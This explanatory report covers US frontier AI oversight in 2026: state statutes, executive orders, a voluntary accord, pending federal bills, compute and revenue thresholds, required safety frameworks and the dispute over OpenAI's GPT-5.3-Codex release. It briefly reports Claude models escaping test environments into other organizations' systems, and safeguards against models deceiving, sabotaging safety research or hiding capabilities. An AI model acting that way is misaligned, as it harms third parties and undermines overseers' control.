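# US Frontier AI Oversight: Who Must Report What, Which Evaluations Count, and Who Is Responsible

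## The laws, orders and agreements now in play

Frontier AI oversight in the United States consists of the laws, orders and promises under which a few companies report on, test and occasionally hold back their most capable AI models. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have. President Donald Trump has signed a two-page accord with six companies and an executive order on models with advanced hacking ability. Members of the House have proposed legislation that would add federal rules to the state laws or, in some versions, replace the state laws with federal ones.

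### Models, weights and tests

The models at issue are very large mathematical functions that turn a user's text, images or files into text, images or computer commands. Billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, determine how it does this. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly against enormous quantities of data. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". In practice the weights are a set of files. A thief who copies the files has the model, and can remove its safeguards and run it without the developer's monitoring. That is why lawmakers worry so much about weight security, and why the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence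 Companies* (2023) described weights as "the most essential part of an AI system".

Illinois defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be used for many different tasks. A chatbot that also writes code qualifies, but a program that only reads mammograms does not, however good it is. A frontier model is a foundation model whose developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. A data center that performs 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to reach that total at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice because real training runs achieve only part of that speed. Lawmakers use the amount of computation in training as a rough stand-in for what the model can do.

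Federal policy has a second "frontier" category. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies the label "covered frontier model" to models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model passes. The order has no training-size test, so a model could fall into one category and not the other.

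An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, such as whether it can write a working attack on a program with a security hole. Others measure what it tends to do, such as how often it cheats when cheating would be easy. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and look for flaws, including ways around the safeguards. Passing a capability test is good evidence that a model has the ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because a more patient tester or a better set-up might have got a different result. This is one reason people argue about who should run the tests.

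Few companies can pay for a training run above 10^26 operations, so laws that use that threshold cover few companies. The Illinois legislature limited the heaviest duties to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Supporters of the laws say catastrophic risk justifies the attention to these companies. The Illinois act covers foreseeable and material risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident has to involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that carries out a cyberattack or an act such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight, or that escapes the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

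Some milder versions of the harms the statutes target have already happened. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. These incidents fell far short of mass casualties, and the case for the statutes still rests largely on a forecast of what more capable models could do. Trump opens Executive Order 14409 with the opposing worry, that burdensome regulation would stifle an industry in which the United States leads.

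### How much force each document has

Statutes are legally binding. Under the Illinois act, the state's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Nobody else can sue under the act, which bars private lawsuits. A state statute formally governs only conduct within the state's reach, but the leading developers offer their models everywhere, and a company that has written a safety document to comply with California law has little reason to withhold it from the rest of the country.

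An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. To put a duty on a private company, the president needs a power that Congress has already granted. Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for showing models to the government before release. It puts no duty on developers and disclaims any authority to create a mandatory license or preclearance. It depends on existing appropriations, and no one can go to court to enforce it against the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

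That disclaimer should be read narrowly, though. It limits what the order's section on frontier models authorizes, while a separate clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Those powers can be considerable, even though the order's own framework is voluntary. For example, the Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability.

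The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. A company that breaks a voluntary agreement like this mostly risks its reputation. Legislators can make a company's promises enforceable, however. In Illinois, a large developer that departs from its own published safety framework will face the same civil penalties as one that never published a framework.

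A bill has no force until both chambers of Congress pass it in the same form and the president signs it, or until two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Politicians also circulate discussion drafts and outlines before introducing a bill. Press coverage tends not to distinguish between these stages, which could lead a developer's lawyer to waste money budgeting for a duty that exists only in an outline.

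Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, and a state rule that conflicts with a federal one gives way even if Congress did not mention preemption. Congress can also set a federal floor, a minimum that states are free to exceed. States can similarly restrict their own cities. The Illinois act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago cannot regulate them itself.

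### From promises to statutes

The first national step was a set of voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House. The companies committed to internal and external security testing before release, to protecting unreleased weights, to sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, and to publishing what their systems could and could not do. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content and to let outsiders report vulnerabilities. Much of this later became law, but at the time there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. Biden's staff said that an executive order was coming and that they would pursue legislation.

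The order followed on 30 October 2023. Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), did reach private companies, because Biden rested its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning roughly a large general model that could seriously help with weapons or hacking or could evade human control. The reports had to cover:

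- current and planned training, and the security around it
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

Until the department wrote its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total power. Biden also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. None of this required a company to get permission before training or releasing a model.

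Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, which shows that an executive order is a weak long-term basis for oversight. But the state laws reuse its threshold of 10^26 operations and, with changes of wording, its list of dangers: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

In late 2023 the Commerce Department set up the government's AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST later signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for publishing test results. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name fits a broader shift that the research service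 sees in federal policy, from AI safety (models that behave as people intend) toward AI security (protection from attack). CAISI still has no founding statute, but a June 2026 draft bill would provide one, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

States began to act as the federal government stepped back. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget package. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that vote with the narrower preemption proposals of 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers. The White House kept pushing for a single national framework, with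 an executive order in December 2025 and legislative recommendations in March 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that states kept legislating anyway.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with one much closer to California's law. Any summary of the Act written before the amendments therefore describes rules that never took effect. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

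Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and it is now Public Act 104-0538. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states' laws share a core template and that the main Illinois addition is an outside audit. Pritzker presented the signing as a substitute for federal action. Capitol News Illinois quotes him as saying that many in Washington are "captive to special interests" that profit from having no rules.

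A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's June article *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with two other Republicans and three Democrats. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of those Democrats, describes tiers of requirements in which developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below. In the Senate, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The accord came on 29 September, the same day as that story, signed by the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia,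 OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

The newest entry is the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November and were still collecting comments on the forthcoming bill text. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

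### Where each instrument stands

| Instrument | Issuer | Legal force | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | California legislature | State statute | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Safety and transparency disclosures |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | New York legislature | State statute | Signed in final form 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosures, with a state office to write rules |
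| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois legislature | State statute | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | Disclosures and outside compliance audits |
| Executive Order 14409 | President Trump | Directs federal agencies; voluntary for developers | Signed 2 June 2026; in force | Cyber defense and early government access to models |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump and six companies | Voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits |
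| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Rep. Obernolte and five co-sponsors | None unless enacted | Introduced 23 July 2026; referred to two House committees | Federal oversight of frontier developers |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | None; an outline | Outline released 19 November 2026; bill text to follow | Federal safety requirements, with room for stricter state laws |

The last two rows are the most likely to change. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, listed no action after the committee referral. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it dies, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again under a new number. Democrats take control of the next Congress and will decide which AI bills get hearings and votes, but Trump, who has resisted calls for new safety rules, keeps the veto. The New York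 and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins.

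## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Under the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act, coverage depends first on how much computation went into a model, and then on how much money the company behind it earns or spends. A company that has never begun training a model above 10^26 operations has no duties as a developer under these rules, however rich it is. Once it begins training one, it is a frontier developer with a basic set of duties. Larger frontier developers, those that also meet the revenue or spending tests, have additional duties.

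### Working out the computation

Engineers usually estimate training computation with the formula C = 6ND, where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses on each piece of text) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, the model trains on. The 6 is a rough count of operations per weight per token. Running a token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Only active weights count because many large models send each token through just part of the network.

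Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

That is 4 percent below the threshold. If the developer spends another 10^25 operations on fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to particular tasks), the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. The enacted California text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York and Illinois have the same rule, and the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same one. In California and New York, a company that has started training and "intends to use" enough computation is already a frontier developer, so it should count planned fine-tuning from the start of training.

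The PDF of the FRONTIER Act prints the exponent flat, so the threshold looks like 10 × 26, or 260 operations, which would cover practically every foundation model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that the sponsors mean 10^26. The bill's definition of a frontier developer also refers to a lettered subsection in a part of the bill where the definitions are numbered. The sponsors will probably get a chance to correct both errors in a new Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

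When a model is near the line, whether it is covered can depend on what counts as training. In reinforcement learning, a model typically generates answers and then trains on them according to how well they score. Suppose the developer in the example skips the fine-tuning and instead has the model write 1.5 trillion tokens and train on all of them. The training takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.96 × 10^25, which is still under the line. But writing the tokens takes about two operations per active weight per token, or 1.2 × 10^24, which would bring the total to 1.008 × 10^26, over the line. Computation "for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes writing the tokens, but neither the state laws nor the bill expressly settles this.

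Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list further questions about how to count training computation. Should a developer count the computation that another model used to produce synthetic training data? Should it count a failed run twice if the run restarts from a saved checkpoint? If models come to learn continuously while customers use them, does all of that use count as training? They think these questions have too many possible answers, and that different states could choose different ones. Two states with the same statutory threshold could then disagree about whether a model exceeds it.

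### The size tests

In California, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act use the same test. All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI, so a supermarket chain with revenue above the threshold would be a large frontier developer if it trained one frontier model.

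New York's original test covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that the switch to a revenue test left fewer developers with the heavier duties.

The FRONTIER Act requires developers to meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the preceding 36 months. A very large frontier developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Developers include their affiliates' revenue and spending in these totals, and must check them again on the first day of each month. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation,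 whatever the accounting treatment. It does not have to relate to frontier models, so a carmaker's work on self-driving software would count. Serving finished models to customers is not listed, so a company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers would have to split the cost.

Three hypothetical developers show how much the tests differ. Each has trained a frontier model, has no affiliates and checks its status on 1 January 2027.

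| Invented developer | Gross revenue | AI development spending over 36 months | Status in California, New York and Illinois | Status under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spender | $60 million over 36 months | $2 billion | Frontier developer, not large | Large |
| Fast seller | $600 million, all of it in 2026 | $700 million | Large | Frontier developer, not large |
| Giant | $12 billion over 36 months, $6 billion of it in 2026 | $25 billion | Large | Very large |

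The fast seller would not be large anywhere until January 1, 2027. Through December 2026, California's test uses revenue from 2025, when the company had none, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in effect. A company that grows this quickly could earn several billion dollars in its first year of sales without being large under any state law until the next January. The bill's monthly check mostly avoids this problem.

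Neither approach covers a laboratory that sells nothing. A company that spent $5 billion of investors' money on frontier models but had no revenue would not count as large in any state, or under the bill, which requires $50 million in revenue. This seems like a gap, since a laboratory with no customers could still use a very capable model internally.

### Compute, size or capability

Lawmakers favor compute thresholds for practical reasons. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that training computation correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also exempts small developers automatically. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can use "scaling laws", which relate computation to performance, to predict roughly how capable a model will be from what goes into it, and prepare before it arrives. These predictions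 become less reliable when more of a model's ability comes from something other than pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training but, in late 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It had learned to reason at length before answering, so much of the relevant computation happened when people used it, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation.

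Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold and notes that no model had reached it when Biden adopted it in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, a category meant for a handful of systems will soon include many ordinary ones.

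A size test helps with that problem by sparing small companies the heavier duties even when their models cross the threshold, but it does nothing about dangerous models below it. Revenue in particular is a better guide to whether a company can afford lawyers than to whether its models are dangerous. The California legislature more or less conceded this in the findings of SB 53, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. Development spending is more closely tied than revenue to what lawmakers care about, because it pays for the chips and researchers that produce capable models.

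Maldonado proposes that Congress direct CAISI to define covered models by the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk, and to keep the definition updated. The law would then cover a small model that could help someone make a weapon, but not a huge, harmless one. Executive Order 14409 already uses a classified capability threshold, though only for hacking. Capability also matters in part under the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can rebut that presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

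The European comparison with the most advanced models has a weakness, however. Suppose a model can give serious help with a biological weapon in 2027, and much better models appear in 2029. A definition that moves with the frontier would drop the older model, even though it would be just as useful to a terrorist as before unless society's defenses had improved. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but people would have to agree on the list and on how to test for each ability.

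Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more basic objection to capability triggers. Dangerous abilities and tendencies may appear during training, when nobody can yet measure them well. And if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. This is a serious problem while governments and the public still depend on developers for much of what they know about these models. The objection suggests using compute or spending to decide who must test and report, and using capability to decide what should happen to a model after testing.

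### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should cover companies, because some risks do not come from any single model's properties. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic secret, letting a foreign government steal it and build its own powerful models. A badly vetted employee might sabotage safety systems. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each far below 10^26 operations, and get something more dangerous than one large model. Or it might combine a highly capable model with little knowledge of biology and a weaker one trained on dangerous biological data.

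They compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, which makes sense because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its practices. A financial product can suddenly become unsafe if the bank behind it fails, so the law regulates the bank. An AI service resembles the financial product because its safety depends on monitoring, security and updates that continue after release.

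Their sample trigger would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It has no revenue or compute threshold. The laboratory with no sales would be covered if its $5 billion were spread roughly evenly over the years, but the heavy spender in the table, at about $670 million a year, would not be. A company-based rule also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one, because the developer could report regularly on all of its systems.

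Existing laws are already partly company-based. California requires large frontier developers to describe their internal governance as well as their tests of particular models. But a company qualifies only if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its published framework has to cover only its frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act's spending tests move somewhat closer to their proposal, but the compute threshold still comes first.

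### Hard cases

**Efficiency gains.** Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 4 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2029, half the legal threshold. The leading companies would probably remain covered, because they would use the savings to build better models above the threshold. Companies a few years behind them could match the dangerous models of 2026 without becoming frontier developers. A spending test has the same weakness if costs fall along with computation. A capability test could still cover the cheaper models if someone tested them.

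**Distilled models.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation. The amendments removed that clause, and SB 53 never had one. A distilled model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train is therefore probably not a frontier model, even if the larger model took 5 × 10^26. Pruning, which means deleting the less useful weights from an existing model, may well be treated differently. The developer is modifying a "preceding foundation model", so the computation from the original run should still count. This difference would be odd, because the two methods may produce equally capable models.

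Regulating the company solves only part of this problem. A large developer would be responsible for its small models as well as its big ones, but an outsider who cheaply distilled the same model would still not be covered.

**Open-weight models.** Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. The state laws count publishing the weights as deployment, so the original developer has the same duties as one that sells access. Later users mostly have none. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts, licenses or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. Someone who fine-tunes such a model also has a strong argument that they are not one, since the California and New York definitions refer to computation that the person "has used, or intends to use". The wording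 in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act is looser. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis shows that under the state's earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model.

Foreign companies get no exemption. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models are available to users in those states, and the federal bill covers entities in "interstate or foreign commerce". But if a foreign laboratory with no American assets publishes a model's weights, a state attorney general may have no practical way to check how much compute was used to train it or to collect a penalty, and the American company that hosts the model is not a frontier developer. A compute test, a spending test and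 a company-based rule all fail in this case for similar reasons. A capability test works a little better because American officials can download the weights and test the model themselves, although they still could not take back copies that others had downloaded.

**Affiliates.** A developer might try to stay under a money threshold by dividing its revenue or spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is manageable, since banking and labor law already have tests for treating commonly controlled companies as one, and there are so few firms that such a maneuver would be easy to spot. The state laws count affiliates, meaning any person that "directly or indirectly" controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that this could include major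 investors. That seems right for an investor with real control, but the statutes do not define control, so a company with one dominant shareholder would want legal advice.

The FRONTIER Act's definition is worse because it covers only control "through an intermediary". Suppose a parent company with $10 billion in revenue directly owns a developer with $30 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending. The parent's revenue counts under the state laws, so the developer is large. Under the bill's literal text, the parent is not an affiliate because there is no intermediary between the two companies, so the developer falls short of the $50 million test. The drafters surely did not intend this, and adding the words "directly or" would fix it.

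### Who can move the lines

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise, but not lower, the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

Allowing the Under Secretary to raise the compute threshold but not lower it makes sense if the main danger is that the law will come to cover hundreds of ordinary models. It also assures startups that an official cannot extend the rules to them without a vote in Congress. But the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are often a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be as dangerous as the models the bill was written for, the Under Secretary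 could not lower the threshold to cover it.

California's Department of Technology can recommend widening or narrowing the coverage of SB 53, but only the legislature can make the changes. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favor tests based on compute and money over tests based on capability. The department must also align its advice with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53.

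Maldonado's proposal would give CAISI far more discretion than either arrangement, which creates legal as well as technical risks. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect clear authorization from Congress for decisions of major economic or political importance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) discusses both developments. If Congress wants an agency to keep a capability definition up to date, it would do well to grant that power explicitly in the statute, including the power to add models the original definition missed.

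## Publishing a safety framework and a report on each model

Under these laws, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its frontier models. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report each time it releases a new frontier model. Both duties already apply in California and will apply in New York from January, and Illinois follows the same template. The FRONTIER Act would create federal versions, with the first frameworks due a year after enactment or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

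### What a framework must cover

The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists ten subjects, and the New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act repeats them almost word for word. Section 4(a) of the FRONTIER Act lists nine. The table splits the states' entry on thresholds and assessment in two to match the FRONTIER Act.

| Subject | What the developer describes in California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
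| Standards | How it uses national and international standards and industry best practice | Much the same |
| Risk thresholds | The capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk | Same |
| Assessment | How it finds out whether a model has reached a threshold | Same |
| Mitigation | What it does to reduce the risk, given the results | No separate entry |
| Release decisions | How it reviews tests and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | Same, but for any internal use |
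| Outside assessment | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Same |
| Weight security | How it protects unreleased weights from tampering and theft | Same |
| Incident response | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Same |
| Governance | How it makes sure that its own staff carry all this out | Same |
| Updating | When it revises the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report | Same |
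| Internal use | How it manages risk from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight | No separate entry |

The missing entry on mitigation looks like a mistake. The bill's entries on release decisions and outside assessment both refer to "such mitigation", but the bill mentions mitigation earlier only in passing, in the entry on best practices. The missing entry on internal use may be deliberate, since large developers would report on internal use to the government separately.

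A reader can check a framework against California's law by looking for a passage on each subject in the middle column. There is little else to check, because the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. SB 53 sets no minimum number of tests and no level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. A company could write that it hires outside assessors when it thinks they would help, and could fairly argue that it had described its approach.

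New York's wording is stronger, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. Nobody has defined "in detail" yet, but the new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules. A company is unlikely to keep a vague framework for California and a detailed one for New York on the same website, so New York's standard may set the level of detail for the whole country.

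### The report on each model

The basic transparency report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Only a large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. The state laws let the developer put all this in a system card, the long technical document that companies already tend to publish with a major model.

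None of the lists includes the amount of computation used to train the model. A reader will often have to estimate it, or take the developer's word, to know whether the model is a frontier model and therefore covered by the law.

The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, so outside testers can have it for weeks before any report is published. A model that stays inside the company does not need a report either, although large developers must send officials summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

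A substantially modified model also needs a new report. Suppose a developer gives a chatbot it has already released the ability to control a user's computer. In California and New York, the developer applies criteria from its own framework to decide whether that is a substantial modification. Under the FRONTIER Act, the change would be substantial if it was significant and called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill lists new features and the release of weights as examples, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write more precise criteria within 180 days of enactment.

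The bill differs from the state laws in three other ways. It would extend the risk-assessment part of the report to every frontier developer, though a smaller developer with no framework would have no framework assessments to report. The summaries would have to be machine-readable, which would help researchers compare many models. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publication, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary by the time of deployment.

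### Redactions, revisions and false statements

In California and New York, a developer may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. For example, if a company blacks out a score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, a reader should still see that a score is missing and that the reason is public safety.

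The FRONTIER Act adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted reasons for redaction, a broad phrase that could cover much of a framework's content. The bill offsets this by requiring the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which the state laws do not require.

The redaction rules probably matter less than they seem to, because a developer can often leave information out without redacting anything. State law requires only a summary of test results. A company can write "The model remained below our threshold" as its summary and have no redaction to explain.

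A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It does not need anyone's approval, and the change can make the framework weaker. SB 53 also does not clearly settle which version the developer must follow before it publishes the new one. Suppose a company raises a risk threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March that the old threshold would have stopped, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the company had to follow the version on its website until it replaced it, and that seems the better reading.

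SB 53 and the RAISE Act bar any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. They also bar large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans apply to blog posts and interviews as well as formal reports, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower, covering only statements in transparency reports that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading.

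The penalties for all this are as follows.

| | California | New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can face a penalty | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Any frontier developer |
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |

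A developer that published a required report 30 days late would face at most $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation, but up to $30 million under the bill, which counts violations by the day. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. The state penalty clauses don't cover smaller frontier developers, so neither act sets a fine if they fail to publish the basic report it requires on each model.

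### One threshold, from wording to release

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the argument that followed, which shows how the safety framework and the model report work together.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "high" risk level for cybersecurity, which in effect means that a model could facilitate significant harm through hacking, especially if automated or used at scale. The framework's special safeguards for that level are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the high level.

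The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI therefore needed to have the special safeguards in place before release and did not appear to have them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had written that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company judged that the model lacked that ability and released it.

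| Step | What OpenAI made public | What an outsider can check | What an outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A framework with a high level for cybersecurity and safeguards tied to it | Whether the company's later reading fits the words | What the company understood the words to mean when it wrote them |
| Cyber result | That the model reached the high level | How well the released model can hack, by testing it | How the model performed internally without its usual safeguards |
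| Autonomy result | That the model did not show long-range autonomy | How the model does on public tests of long tasks | The judgments of OpenAI's internal experts |
| Release | That the model completed the company's testing and governance process | The release date | What the internal advisers recommended, and which safeguards were running |

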